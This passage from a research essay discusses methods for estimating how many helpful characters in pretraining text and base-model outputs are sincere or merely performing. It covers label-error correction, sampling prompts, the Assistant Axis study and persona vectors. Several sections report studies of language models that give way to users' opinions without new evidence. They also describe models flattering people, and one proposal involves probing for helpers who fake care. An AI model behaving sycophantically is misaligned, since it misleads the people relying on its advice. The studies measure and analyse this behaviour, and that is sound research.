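Fiedler tested what happens when this condition fails. In one case, a language model judged whether two other models had answered biology questions correctly. Its J was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Reusing one set of error rates for both could make the worse model look better.

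The condition is unlikely to hold for helpers, because some performers are much harder to detect than others. Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 0.7 on forums and 0.4 on novels, with a specificity of 0.9 on both. If it flags 20% of the helpers in novels, the correct estimate is 33%, but using the forum error rates would give 17%. Auditors should therefore measure errors within each major stratum, which requires more hand labels, especially in the strata with the most skilled performers.

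### Combining hand labels with machine labels

Prediction-powered inference is another way to correct machine labels, and it doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Auditors measure how much the machine overcounts or undercounts in a random hand-labelled sample, and subtract that difference from its result on the whole collection:

estimate = machine's share in the large set − (machine's share in the hand sample − coders' share in the hand sample)

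Suppose a machine flags 20% of a million helper passages as performed. Coders label 400 random passages from the same population and find 76 performers, or 19%. The machine flagged 53 of those 76 and 32 of the other 324, or 21.25% of the sample. It overcounted by 2.25 points, and subtracting that from 20% gives a corrected estimate of 17.75%.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the corrected estimate is unbiased even if the machine is biased, because the hand-labelled sample measures the bias. In every example in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the method, the confidence intervals based on uncorrected machine labels missed the true value.

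Sometimes the machine is so inaccurate that subtracting its errors adds noise. Angelopoulos (2023), in *PPI++*, presents a version that adjusts how much the machine's labels count:

estimate = coders' share + λ × (machine's share in the large set − machine's share in the hand sample)

When λ is 1, this is the same as the original method, and when it is 0, the machine's labels have no effect. The method chooses the value that should give the narrowest interval, which is about 0.55 in this example. Here is how the approaches compare on the same data:

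| Method | Estimated performed share | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Machine labels alone | 20.0% | 19.9–20.1% |
| Coders' labels alone | 19.0% | 15.2–22.8% |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 16.9% | 11.5–22.3% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 17.8% | 14.1–21.4% |
| PPI++ | 18.3% | 15.2–21.5% |

The interval from the machine labels alone is extremely narrow because it doesn't account for labelling errors. The original prediction-powered method gives an estimate only slightly more precise than one from the 400 hand labels alone. Even with PPI++, the million machine labels improve the estimate only as much as about 200 more hand labels would.

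With a better classifier, one with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.97, the 400 hand labels and the machine's labels together would be as informative as about 2,000 hand labels alone. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for choosing the number of hand labels in advance. A small pilot could show whether running a classifier over the whole corpus is worthwhile.

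Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference gives more precise estimates than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because it can remain unbiased when the calibration set has a different mix of labels from the target. If an audit's coders can label a random sample of the corpus, PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, is better. If the known performers come from fraud convictions or disclosed sponsorships, their frequency in the calibration set is arbitrary, so only Rogan–Gladen is suitable, provided the judge's error rates are similar in the calibration set and the corpus.

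Neither method corrects the coders' mistakes. If the coders and the machine both miss that Ruth is performing on her hearing-aid page, the estimated share of performers won't include her. The corrected figure estimates what the coders would have found if they had read everything.

Auditors should also estimate the undetermined share separately, because more labels can make that figure more precise without revealing those helpers' motives.

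The intervals also need to allow for passages that resemble each other. Twelve scenes with the same devoted nurse provide less evidence than twelve scenes with different helpers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* deals with a similar problem by repeatedly resampling whole papers instead of individual pairs of comments. An audit of helpers could resample whole documents, or whole websites if one company wrote hundreds of similar pages.

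### Weighting by document, token or repetition

Even with perfect labels, the share depends on the unit of counting, as in the earlier example of a novel, a forum thread and four product pages. In Dolma 3, academic PDFs are about 2% of the documents but nearly 14% of the tokens. Elazar and colleagues found that in C4, an older web corpus, the most pages come from the New York Times's website but the most tokens come from Google's patent site.

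Repetition also affects the share. Dolma 3 first removed duplicates from its web pages, which reduced 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion, and then repeated the pages that a quality classifier scored highest, up to seven times. A sales pitch copied across thousands of websites may therefore appear once, while a well-written guide appears seven times.

Consider an invented corpus with 1,000 helper passages:

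| Source | Documents | Passages | Tokens per passage | Performed share | Copies in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum threads | 120 | 600 | 150 | 10% | 1 |
| Sales pages | 200 | 200 | 400 | 90% | 1 |
| Advice guides | 200 | 200 | 500 | 30% | 7 |

The performed share depends on the weighting:

| Weighting | Performed share |
|---|---|
| By document | 48% |
| By passage | 30% |
| By token | 41% |
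| By token, including repeated copies | 33% |

Sales pages again count for more when we weight by document or token instead of by passage. Including repetitions reduces the sales pages' influence, because the model is trained on the advice guides seven times.

The last row comes closest to what the model processes during pretraining. But the model probably learns less from a seventh copy than from the first. *Olmo 3* cites research showing that the benefit of repeating a document falls quickly after a few copies. An auditor could report the share both with and without repetitions, since the effect on the model is probably between the two.

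Repeating an entire corpus doesn't change the share. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the smallest OLMo 2 models made one pass through their pretraining mix, while the largest made one and a half. If the extra half is a random selection, the count of every kind of helper grows by the same factor. The share changes only when some documents receive more copies than others.

Auditors also need to avoid counting repetitions twice. The training version of Dolma 3 already contains the extra copies, so a random sample from it will include repeated pages more often. A sample from the collection before repetition needs weights to account for the copies.

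### What open corpora reveal about closed ones

These methods require access to the text, and the leading laboratories don't publish their training data. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google choose what to disclose about this data, and usually give only basics such as its size, main sources and cutoff date. Even a company that releases a model's weights may keep the training data private. Šekrst similarly writes that tracing phrases is possible only when the developer has published the data from each stage of training.

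Open corpora can still provide a reasonable first estimate for the web pages in a closed one, since developers draw on much of the same public web. If several open corpora with different filters had similar shares of performed helpers, a completely different share in a closed corpus's web pages would be surprising. Ceron and colleagues found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in all three pretraining corpora they studied, but the ratio ranged from 1.77 to 2.55. Audits of open corpora might likewise show which kind of helper is more common without giving a reliable figure for a closed corpus.

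The parts of a closed corpus that don't come from the public web are a bigger problem. Suppose an audit finds that 20% of helpers in open web text are performing, and that similar text provides 60% of the helpers in the closed corpus. If we know nothing about the remaining 40%, the overall share could be anywhere from 12% to 52%, even if the 20% figure is exact. Licensed novels might contain many helpers whose sincerity the narrator confirms, while customer-service transcripts might contain few such helpers.

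A laboratory could run the audit on its own corpus and publish the results without releasing the text. Readers would need the codebook, the sampling method and weights, and the measured error rates to judge the estimate. An outside auditor could check the coding by labelling a random subset under a confidentiality agreement. A few hundred passages would be enough to reveal large errors.

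## Sampling characters from base models and coding them

A corpus audit needs the training text, which most developers keep private, but some of them release their base models. A researcher can have such a model write thousands of helpful characters, then code them like any other helper passages. This estimates the mix of sincere and performed helpers that the model produces in a given context, which may differ from the mix in its training text.

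### Why a continuation is a draw from a mixture

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, treat a base model as a mixture of possible speakers. Its training text comes from many people with different beliefs, feelings and goals, and usually nothing in the text labels those states. Writing a continuation is then like picking a plausible speaker and writing what that speaker would say next:

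chance of a continuation = sum over all speakers of (chance of the speaker, given the context × chance that this speaker writes it)

Suppose that, after the opening of a support chat, there is a 50% chance that the helper is a volunteer, a 40% chance that they are a salaried agent and a 10% chance that they are a fraudster. Volunteers never ask for a card number in their next message, agents ask for one 5% of the time and fraudsters 40% of the time. The request then appears in 0 + 2 + 4 = 6% of continuations. When it appears, the chance that the helper is a fraudster rises from 10% to 67%, so the rest of the chat will probably be fraudulent.

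Coders need to label every continuation separately, because the opening doesn't determine what the helper is like. Kang and colleagues point out that a short description fits many different people, so two runs can give the same character contradictory traits without either being wrong. A friendly accountant, for example, may turn out to be devoted in one continuation and a thief in another.

The mixture matches human writing only if the corpus is representative and the model has learned it well. Kang and colleagues compared seven base models with their instruction-tuned versions (models trained further to follow requests) on five collections of conversations. The base models predicted people's real replies about as well as their own. The instruction-tuned versions predicted their own replies very well and people's much less well, which makes them a poor substitute for base models here. However,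 many of the human replies came from people using a chatbot or a booking service, so the test gives less evidence about helpers than about the people they help.

Sampling settings can also distort the mix. Many programs lower the "temperature", which makes likely words even more likely. If the next word decides whether a helper is sincere or performing, and the model gives those outcomes probabilities of 60% and 40%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 69% and 31%. A temperature of 1 keeps the probabilities the model learned.

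Base models sometimes wander off topic or lose track of a speaker's intentions in a long conversation. Kang and colleagues therefore propose having a base model write several candidates and an instruction-tuned model choose the best. This improved realism in their experiments, but it could bias a count of sincere helpers. If 70% of candidates are sincere and the second model always picks a sincere one when it can, choosing between two candidates would make 91% of the selected helpers sincere. It would be safer to use the second model only to reject incoherent text, and to check whether it rejects one kind of helper more often.

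### Four kinds of prompt

The simplest prompt is a bare dialogue, with a user's question followed by the label "Assistant". This didn't work well in 2021. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) left completely unprompted models out of one comparison because these models would probably not keep to the dialogue format or mark the end of a reply.

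Askell and colleagues' prompt of fourteen sample conversations was about 4,600 words long and showed an assistant that was always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers wrote it without much planning. None of the conversations shows the assistant refusing a dangerous request, but the models often avoided harmful behaviour. The researchers attributed this to the "personality" that the prompt conveyed. A base model can evidently infer traits that the examples never show.

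The fourteen conversations are a poor way to sample helpers in general because they select for polite and accurate ones. They do much less to separate a helper who cares from one who wants approval, since either could have written those answers. Askell and colleagues had a related worry, that a prompted model might present "an honest-seeming facade", for example by implying that it can book a flight.

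A self-description prefill constrains the character less. The researcher supplies a few words, such as "My job is to", and the model's continuation establishes who is speaking. The disadvantage is that performers also describe themselves as caring, so a self-description is weak evidence that a character is sincere.

Third-person stories can supply much better evidence of motive because the narrator can report what the helper thinks or does alone. They also affect which characters appear. Šekrst put questions about inner life to a small OLMo 2 base model in five framings, including a bare question and a story about a chatbot. The model wrote as an AI speaking in the first person 765 times across its training checkpoints, and 74% of those cases came from the story. With the bare question, the rate was 0.8%. A researcher who wants to study AI helpers in a base model may therefore have to ask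 for a story about one.

### The Assistant Axis study

The most detailed published study of helpful characters in base models is *The Assistant Axis*, by Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026). It began with post-trained models. The researchers and a language model drew up 275 roles, from consultants and gamers to ghosts, and wrote five instructions for playing each one. Three models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) then answered 240 questions under each instruction, giving 1,200 responses per role from each model.

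An LLM judge removed responses that didn't play the role. Lu and colleagues averaged the model's internal activations over the remaining responses to get one vector, or list of numbers, for each role. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these vectors varied most.

The first direction was very similar in all three models. It had bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The models' default Assistant was close to the consultants. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average of the roles, an axis that closely resembled the first direction.

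To find out whether the axis existed before post-training, they extracted it from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it, at various strengths, to the activations of the matching base models. This technique is called steering. The base models then completed five prefills:

| About purpose | About traits |
|---|---|
| "My job is to" | "I would describe myself as" |
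| "My purpose is to" | "People would say I am" |
| "I exist to" | |

Each model generated 400 completions for every prefill at every steering strength. An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, first summarised each completion in a few words. The researchers used the summaries to choose ten labels for purpose and ten for traits, which the judge applied in a second pass. Each completion about purpose received one label, and each completion about traits received up to three.

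Steering both base models toward the Assistant made their completions describe more supportive and professional jobs, such as therapist and consultant, and fewer spiritual or religious ones. Agreeable traits such as "friendly" and "kind" also appeared more often. Extraverted and neurotic traits became less common in Gemma's completions, and traits related to openness became less common in Llama's. Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant mainly inherits from helpful, harmless human characters already in the base model, and that post-training later adds associations such as being an AI.

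The mix of helpers depends partly on how researchers compute the direction. When Lu and colleagues steered Gemma with the first principal component instead of the axis, the model described more professional occupations and fewer in mental health. In Llama 3.1 70B, that component didn't clearly separate Assistant-like characters from the rest, and the results were ambiguous. So the study is good evidence that the Assistant resembles human helpers, but weaker evidence about whether it is closer to a therapist or a consultant.

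The labels record a character's occupation and manner, which don't show its motive. The "professional" label covers lawyers, financial advisers, consultants and sales staff, so an adviser who cares about a client gets the same label as one who wants a commission. "Caring", "kind" and "helpful" all count as agreeableness, but they are only the character's description of itself. "Selfish" is the only listed trait close to a motive, and the judge's instructions group it with "anxious" and "moody" under neuroticism.

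Sampling self-descriptions also over-represents text that people write to make a good impression. The labelling instructions mention estate agents, tarot readers and dating profiles, which suggests that the completions included such characters. "My job is to help families find a home they love" probably comes from an estate agent's website.

A researcher who wants to measure the base model's own mix of characters should code the unsteered completions, since the steered ones show which characters are associated with the axis.

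### Deference before post-training

Giving way to a user who offers no new evidence bears on motive, because a helper who wants approval has a reason to do it and one who cares about the user has a reason to stand by good advice. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, measured this behaviour in 741 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) from 30 lines of models. Of these checkpoints, 504 were from pretraining.

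In one of Huang and Cai's 240 moral scenarios, the narrator puts peanuts in a friend's cookies because the friend has a deadly nut allergy. The user asks whether this was wrong or acceptable. Huang and Cai write the assistant's first verdict themselves and run every scenario once with each verdict. The user then states an opinion, challenges the answer ("Are you sure?") or makes a neutral remark, and asks for a second verdict. For this verdict, they read the model's probabilities for the two possible words.

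They measure deference as how far the second verdict moves toward the user's stated opinion, and capitulation as how much more often the model abandons the first verdict under pressure than after the neutral remark. The neutral remark is an important control because one model, OLMo-3 7B, abandoned the first verdict 46% of the time after it late in pretraining.

Most of the models gave way to a stated opinion before any post-training, but they began doing so at different points. The effect is measured as the number of percentage points by which the opinion raised the chance of abandoning the verdict. In OLMo-3 7B, it rose from 24 to 59 points within 2,000 training steps, just after the developers introduced data containing instructions in the middle of training. K2-Horizon 3.7B already gave way at the first checkpoint tested. In Apertus v1 8B, the effect stayed low throughout pretraining,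 then rose from 10 to 27 points when the developers fine-tuned the model on example conversations. Between the base model and the released one, the effect typically changed by 11 points, rising in some model lines and falling in others.

Base models were much worse at predicting *which* scenarios would make the released assistant give way. Huang and Cai scored these predictions on a scale where 0 means no information beyond how the model behaves without pressure, and 1 is the score of the released model itself. For six released models that shared a base with others, the base scored at most 0.15. Checkpoints of the same released models after preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, scored between 0.85 and 0.98.

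In the peanut scenario, the user's opinion raised the chance that Hermes-3 would abandon its verdict from 12% to 94%. For Meta's assistant, built from the same Llama 3.1 8B base, the chance rose only from 49% to 60%. A base model might therefore show how common approval-seeking is without showing where an assistant will seek approval. The main exceptions were five models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base, without example conversations. For these, the base scored between 0.33 and 0.94 on a combined measure of pressure.

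These results don't measure sincerity directly. The test counts a change of verdict even when the first verdict was wrong, and an honest but unsure adviser might also change a verdict. Huang and Cai can't isolate the cause of the jump in OLMo-3, since several parts of training changed together. They also cite another study in which base models rarely gave up their *own* correct answers under a bare challenge, while post-trained models did. The planted verdict may explain some of the difference between the two studies, because a model may be less likely to defend an answer it would never have given.

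### A proposed test of motive

The design below is a proposal that nobody appears to have run. It builds the codebook's main question into the prompt: what does a helper do when the rewarded action is not the one that is good for the other person?

Each opening should show somebody helping without revealing why. For example, Karim runs a café and has received a letter from the tax office. Denise, a bookkeeper, reads it twice and says they will answer it together. The researcher then adds one of four endings and lets the base model continue:

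| Version | Words added to the opening | What the coder looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | "By Thursday it had taken three evenings, and he couldn't pay her. Denise" | Whether she carries on, and why |
| Absence | "Karim thanked her and left. When the door had closed, Denise" | What she does when he can't see her |
| Diary | "That night, Denise wrote in her diary:" | The reasons she gives in private |
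| Control | "The next morning, Denise" | How often a motive appears without a push |

The procedure has five steps:

1. Write openings in many settings, such as forums, hospitals, shops and help desks, and have other readers confirm that each leaves the motive open.
2. Draw the same number of continuations for every opening and version, at a temperature of 1.
3. Mix in continuations that people have written for some of the same openings, and put everything in random order.
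4. Have two coders label each text as sincere, performed, mixed or undetermined, without knowing which model or person wrote it.
5. Report the four shares separately for each setting and version.

The coders can't be blind to the version, because they can recognize a diary from its form. Hiding which model wrote each text still prevents them from judging one model more generously than another.

The hardship should be moderate, because the codebook doesn't count stopping under severe hardship as evidence. The coder should also be cautious with the diary, because people can deceive themselves in private. "I do like to feel needed" might be evidence of a second motive or just a passing thought, so the coder should also look at what the character does.

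Researchers could check the method by having the model continue truncated stories like those in the proposed tests of intent classifiers. If the helper turns out to be performing in 45% of the real stories but only 30% of the continuations, the model makes helpers sincere too often, at least in that kind of story. Without this comparison, researchers couldn't tell whether a high share of sincere helpers came from the corpus or from the model's limited writing ability.

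### How many continuations to draw

For a simple random sample, the number of labels needed to estimate a share is:

number = 1.96² × share × (1 − share) ÷ margin²

With a share near 50% and a margin of error of 5 percentage points, the required sample is 3.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.0025, or about 384 characters. Sampling that many from each of two models would also give an 80% chance of detecting a difference if their shares were 50% and 60%.

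Undetermined helpers increase the number. If half the continuations reveal no motive, the researcher needs about 768 to get 384 with usable evidence.

Continuations of the same opening also tend to resemble each other. Statisticians adjust for this with a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (usable continuations per opening − 1) × correlation

If the correlation between continuations of the same opening is 0.2, taking 20 from each opening gives a design effect of 4.8, and the researcher would need about 1,844 usable continuations from 93 openings. Taking 5 from each reduces the design effect to 1.8, so the researcher would need to write 139 openings but code only about 692 usable continuations.

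If half of all continuations are undetermined, the model has to write ten per opening to get five usable ones. That makes 1,390 continuations for one version of the test and 5,560 for all four. Coding all 5,560 at three minutes each would take one person about 278 hours. An LLM judge could label most of them if people labelled a random subset, which could be used to correct for the judge's errors as in a corpus audit.

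The 400 completions that Lu and colleagues drew for each prefill are enough to estimate a share for that prefill to within about 5 points. But if researchers want to generalise to other wordings, and the correlation is again 0.2, even a million completions of five prefills would give no more precision than 25 independent completions.

### Wording and setting

Small changes to a prompt can change which character appears in the continuation, and more pretraining doesn't remove this effect. Šekrst compared how often the OLMo 2 base model denied having an inner life under five prompt framings. The rates differed by 0.4 percentage points before training, by more than 30 after the first billion tokens, and by 43 after four trillion.

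Changing the task may affect a model's answers more than rewording the prompt. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five post-trained models make more than 1.2 million choices between pairs of options, either in answer to a bare question or while writing something such as a news article or a Reddit post. The task shifted the models' preferences far more than paraphrasing the question did. When the researchers calculated how much of one outcome a model would trade for another, the typical rate changed by a factor of about 2.5 between tasks.

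The bare question didn't match the average of the others, either. In a comparison of countries, it shifted all five models toward richer countries relative to each model's average across tasks. Base models may behave differently, but a researcher shouldn't assume that a bare dialogue gives a neutral estimate of the mix of helpers. Testing several paraphrases in each setting would show how much of the variation comes from wording alone.

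The average share of sincere helpers depends on how the settings are weighted, and no single weighting is correct. If 80% of helpers in hospital stories and 40% of helpers in shop stories are sincere, the average is 60% with equal numbers of each kind of story and 50% with three shop stories for every hospital story. Researchers could weight the settings by how often they occur in an audited corpus, or include only those that resemble an assistant's work.

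### Text from earlier assistants

The training data of recent base models often includes the output of earlier assistants. Some of it comes from web pages that quote chatbots, and some from instruction data that developers add before post-training. A polite, caring helper in a sampled dialogue may therefore be modeled on ChatGPT rather than on a nurse or a forum volunteer.

In the Assistant Axis study, Lu and colleagues can't rule out that assistant transcripts contributed to the agreeable traits, because Google and Meta haven't published the text that Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 were trained on. The therapists and consultants are better evidence of human sources, because assistants don't usually claim those jobs.

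A little contamination may not matter much. The OLMo 2 corpus contains some assistant transcripts, but Šekrst found that the base model did not complete "As an AI language model, I don't have" the way assistants do. It gave "feelings" a probability of 0.1% and "access" 96%, which fits how often people write "I don't have access" for ordinary reasons. Fine-tuning on example conversations raised "feelings" to 25%. Apertus also had instruction-style text in its pretraining data and did not become very deferential, whereas OLMo-3 changed abruptly. The amount of such text and when it appears in training probably both matter.

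Text *about* AI can also have an effect. *Alignment Pretraining* trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on extra synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well, and the models' misalignment scores fell from 45% to 9%. So when a prompt labels a helper "Assistant", the continuation may depend as much on how the corpus portrays AI as on how it portrays helpers.

To check whether the sample partly reflects earlier AI assistants, researchers can replace "User" and "Assistant" with "Client" and "Adviser", or with two names, and see whether the share of sincere helpers changes. They can also compare that share in checkpoints from before and after the developers added instruction data. A large change in either test would suggest contamination.

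Using an older model avoids most of the problem. Pythia, for example, was trained on the Pile, which predates the spread of chatbot transcripts. But the Pythia models that Šekrst tested have at most 1.4 billion parameters, and models that small may not write convincing characters.

### Flat characters and plot twists

A weak model may write a helper who has no recognisable motive, or whose motive changes from one paragraph to the next. Askell and colleagues found that their long prompt seemed to confuse small models and worsened those models' performance on other tasks, while larger models performed well with it. Coders might label a weak model's helpers undetermined or mixed even if its corpus contained many helpers with clear motives.

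Inconsistent characters can also pull the estimate toward 50%. Suppose a model starts out with a sincere helper 80% of the time, but mistakenly switches to the opposite motive in 30% of continuations. Coders would find 62% sincere (56% from sincere helpers who stayed sincere and 6% from performers who became sincere).

Huang and Cai screened their checkpoints with questions that had known answers, and marked the checkpoints that failed. A similar screen would work here. The researcher could state in the opening that Denise plans to overcharge Karim, or that she would help him for nothing, and ask coders to identify the motive from the continuation alone. If they often can't, the model isn't suitable for the main test.

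Stronger models have the opposite problem. They have learned that a narrator who follows a helper into an empty room usually has a reason, which may be that she is hiding something. Suppose 80% of the helpers in a collection of novels are sincere. If narrators show 10% of the sincere helpers alone after helping, and 40% of the performers, then only half the helpers in those scenes are sincere. A base model that had learned the novels perfectly would make Denise a performer half the time once she was alone after helping.

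That 50% would be accurate only for scenes of this kind, not for helpers in general. Diaries in fiction have the same bias, since authors often use them to disclose secrets. The control version helps show how strong the effect is, because "The next morning, Denise" doesn't lead readers to expect a revelation. The researcher could also set the absence version in a work log or an ordinary email to a colleague, where readers expect fewer twists.

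## Reading character traits from a model's internal activations

The methods so far judge helpers by the text itself. Researchers can also have a model read a passage about a helper and examine the model's internal activations. A pattern that reliably differs between sincere helpers and performing ones could help label a corpus. Researchers have found patterns like this for several traits, including sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people and agree with them regardless of the facts. Nobody appears to have published one for sincerity.

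### How to compute a persona vector

A language model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers at every layer of its network. A persona vector is a direction in the space of these lists that corresponds to a character trait. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in *Persona Vectors* (2025). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) and Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the procedure. For sycophancy, it goes as follows:

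1. A strong language model receives a description of the trait and writes pairs of instructions, one asking for flattery and the other for honesty.
2. The model under study answers the same questions under both instructions.
3. An LLM judge scores the answers, and the researchers discard any that are incoherent or don't show the intended behaviour.
4. The researchers average the activations over each answer at one layer, then average the two groups of answers separately.
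5. They subtract one average from the other:

**v** = mean activation of answers with the trait − mean activation of answers without it

Suppose a model used only three numbers per token. If the sycophantic answers average (2, 5, 1) and the honest ones average (2, 1, 4), subtracting the honest average from the sycophantic one gives the vector (0, 4, −3), which has length 5.

The same vector can score any text:

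score = (text's mean activation − mean activation of all texts) · **v** ÷ length of **v**

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. A text whose activations differ from the overall mean by (1, 3, −1) scores (0 + 12 + 3) ÷ 5 = 3, which is toward the sycophantic side.

Researchers test the vector by steering. Adding a multiple of a sycophancy vector to the activations should produce more flattery, and subtracting it should produce less. They usually choose the layer where steering has the strongest effect. Lu and colleagues, who mapped the Assistant Axis, also used this procedure to compute vectors for 240 traits.

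### Scoring text before training on it

Runjin Chen and colleagues also used persona vectors to screen training data. They measured how far the activations for each example differ along the vector from those for the starting model's own answer. Suppose an example praises a hopeless business plan and scores 3 for sycophancy, while the model's own answer would score 0.5. The difference of 2.5 suggests that training on the example would make the model more sycophantic. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, this method catches examples that filters based on language models miss. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that the vectors predicted how fine-tuning would change a model's personality.

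A researcher could use the same step to label a pretraining corpus. The closest published attempt is *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), which scored samples from the training stages of three open models for sycophancy. For OLMo 3 7B, the average score was −0.077 for pretraining text, +0.052 for the example conversations used in post-training and +0.066 for pairs of better and worse answers. Almost none of the 3,998 pretraining samples scored in the top 2.5% of all the training data.

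It is hard to believe that a large web corpus contains almost no strong flattery, as this result would imply if taken literally. The format of the text probably explains some of the result. Yang and colleagues averaged over only the assistant's words in conversations but over every word in pretraining text, so a single flatterer in a long document would barely affect the document's score. The highest-scoring datasets also contained many words such as "pleased" and "glad", while the lowest-scoring ones were drier and more factual, so the vector may partly measure cheerfulness.

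It also affected OLMo 3 unevenly. Adding it raised the model's judged sycophancy only from 27.2 to 28.0 out of 100, while subtracting it lowered the score by 11 points.

An audit of helpful characters should score individual passages in which they appear, rather than whole pages, and compare passages within the same genre. Scoring single words would probably be too fine-grained. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to stop models from learning unwanted traits by removing the tokens that expressed them, and found this less reliable for broad, diffuse traits. Sincerity is probably one of these, since it tends to show in what a character does over a whole scene.

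### How early the vectors form

A base model would be of little use for scoring its pretraining corpus if persona vectors formed only during post-training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) in 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, saved between 4.2 billion and 6.1 trillion tokens into training.

Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers replaced the instructions with descriptions of a man called Alex. In one sycophantic version, he has "an almost pathological compulsion to please those around him", and in its opposite, he prides himself on intellectual honesty. The model then continued a sentence about Alex, such as one in which someone asks him whether a friend's business idea is brilliant.

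Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens. They may form earlier, but the method only works on a model that can already write coherently. Humour developed much more slowly than the other traits and was still weak at the end of pretraining. To check that the effects were specific to each trait, the researchers also steered with random vectors and with vectors computed from shuffled labels. The real vectors changed the trait scores 3 to 10 times as much.

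Vectors from early checkpoints could steer the finished assistant, although later ones generally worked better. Their direction changed considerably, and the earliest usable vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to those from the end of pretraining. A similarity of 1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

The main results also held for Apertus-8B, whose first public checkpoint comes 1.4% of the way through pretraining. One exception was that evil vectors from checkpoints before the 13 trillion token mark, out of 15 trillion, had almost no effect on the finished assistant.

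A base model can evidently learn a direction for sycophancy from ordinary text, so it is reasonable to look for a sincerity direction in base models too. However, we can't tell how common a trait is from when its direction forms during training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that simple traits that are widespread online form first, but they didn't count examples of each trait in the corpus.

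### A proposed direction for sincerity

The following design is a proposal that nobody appears to have tried. Researchers would write pairs of stories in which the helper says exactly the same words for different reasons:

| Part of the story | Sincere version | Performed version |
|---|---|---|
| Shared opening | Ana earned forty pounds whenever a customer put off signing. | Ana earned forty pounds whenever a customer put off signing. |
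| Motive | She had forgotten the money and was afraid that Luke would lose his flat. | She was thinking of the money and didn't care whether Luke lost his flat. |
| Shared dialogue | "Don't sign it yet. Let me read it through with you first." | "Don't sign it yet. Let me read it through with you first." |

The motive has to come before the dialogue because the model's activations at one word can't depend on later words. Both versions mention the money and the flat, so the direction is less likely to reflect only the topic.

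The procedure would have five steps:

1. Write several hundred pairs in different genres, with performers who want pay, approval, a sale or a chance to deceive. Add a third version of each story that gives no motive.
2. Have a base model read the stories, and average its activations over the dialogue only.
3. Subtract the performed average from the sincere average.
4. Use a separate set of stories to choose the layer and two cut-offs, with "undetermined" between them.
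5. Score a random sample of real helper passages, and have coders label some of them so that the estimated share can be corrected as in a corpus audit.

It makes sense to score a sample rather than the whole corpus, because reading a text takes a model roughly a third of the computation needed to train on it.

Parts of this design have worked for other purposes. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) computed a direction for each of twelve emotions, using 300 short stories per emotion. In *LLM Persona Unlearning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) paired answers to the same question and kept a pair only if both answers showed the intended persona. They also listed features that don't count as the trait, such as directness or long-windedness. A list of features that don't count as sincerity should include warmth.

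The closest precedent is Wu and Shi's study of whistleblowers. They wrote 70 everyday events in four versions that differed only in the sentence explaining why somebody acted. They then used these versions to train linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input. One probe used a scale from 0 for self-interest to 1 for concern for others, which is close to the distinction between performed and sincere helpers.

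On that scale, the probe gave a whistleblower who reported fraud inside his clinic 0.05 for concern, while the model's own rating was equivalent to 0.79. A probe might therefore score helpers lower than an LLM judge would. But Wu and Shi point out that a reading near zero shows only that the signal is missing from that one direction, and the model may represent the motive in some other way.

Their probe for self-interest also responded weakly to implied motives. It responded clearly when the text stated that the whistleblower hoped to advance his career. When the text only mentioned that he and the accused colleague were rivals for a job, the model's own rating of self-interest rose by 0.50, but the probe's reading rose by just 0.03. This is a serious problem for an audit because many characters who only perform helpfulness never have their motives stated so plainly.

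### What the direction might measure instead

Even when the dialogue is identical, the activations may reflect something in the motive sentence other than the motive. In Wu and Shi's study, steering toward either self-interest or intent to harm raised the model's ratings of both, so the directions seemed to distinguish good motives from bad ones better than they distinguished bad motives from each other. Vectors for related traits can also overlap. *PERSONA* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.751 between the vectors for "calm" and "dependable", and attributes it to stereotypes in the training text. A direction for sincerity might similarly give high scores to helpers who are merely pleasant.

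Researchers could check for such mistakes with new stories in which the misleading feature points to the wrong answer:

| What the direction might track | Test stories | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Warm tone | A gruff friend who stays all night, and a charming salesman | The friend scores as more sincere |
| Genre | Both kinds of helper in forum threads, and both in novels | The scores separate them within each genre |
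| Words such as "pretend" | A friend who "wasn't pretending to care", and a con artist whose story never uses such words | The friend scores as more sincere |
| The author's motive | A charity's example of a fraudulent call, and a soup advertisement with a devoted grandmother | The caller scores as performed and the grandmother as sincere |

The last test is needed because a model can represent both a character and the author. A direction that tracks the author's traits instead of the character's would label the charity's caller as sincere.

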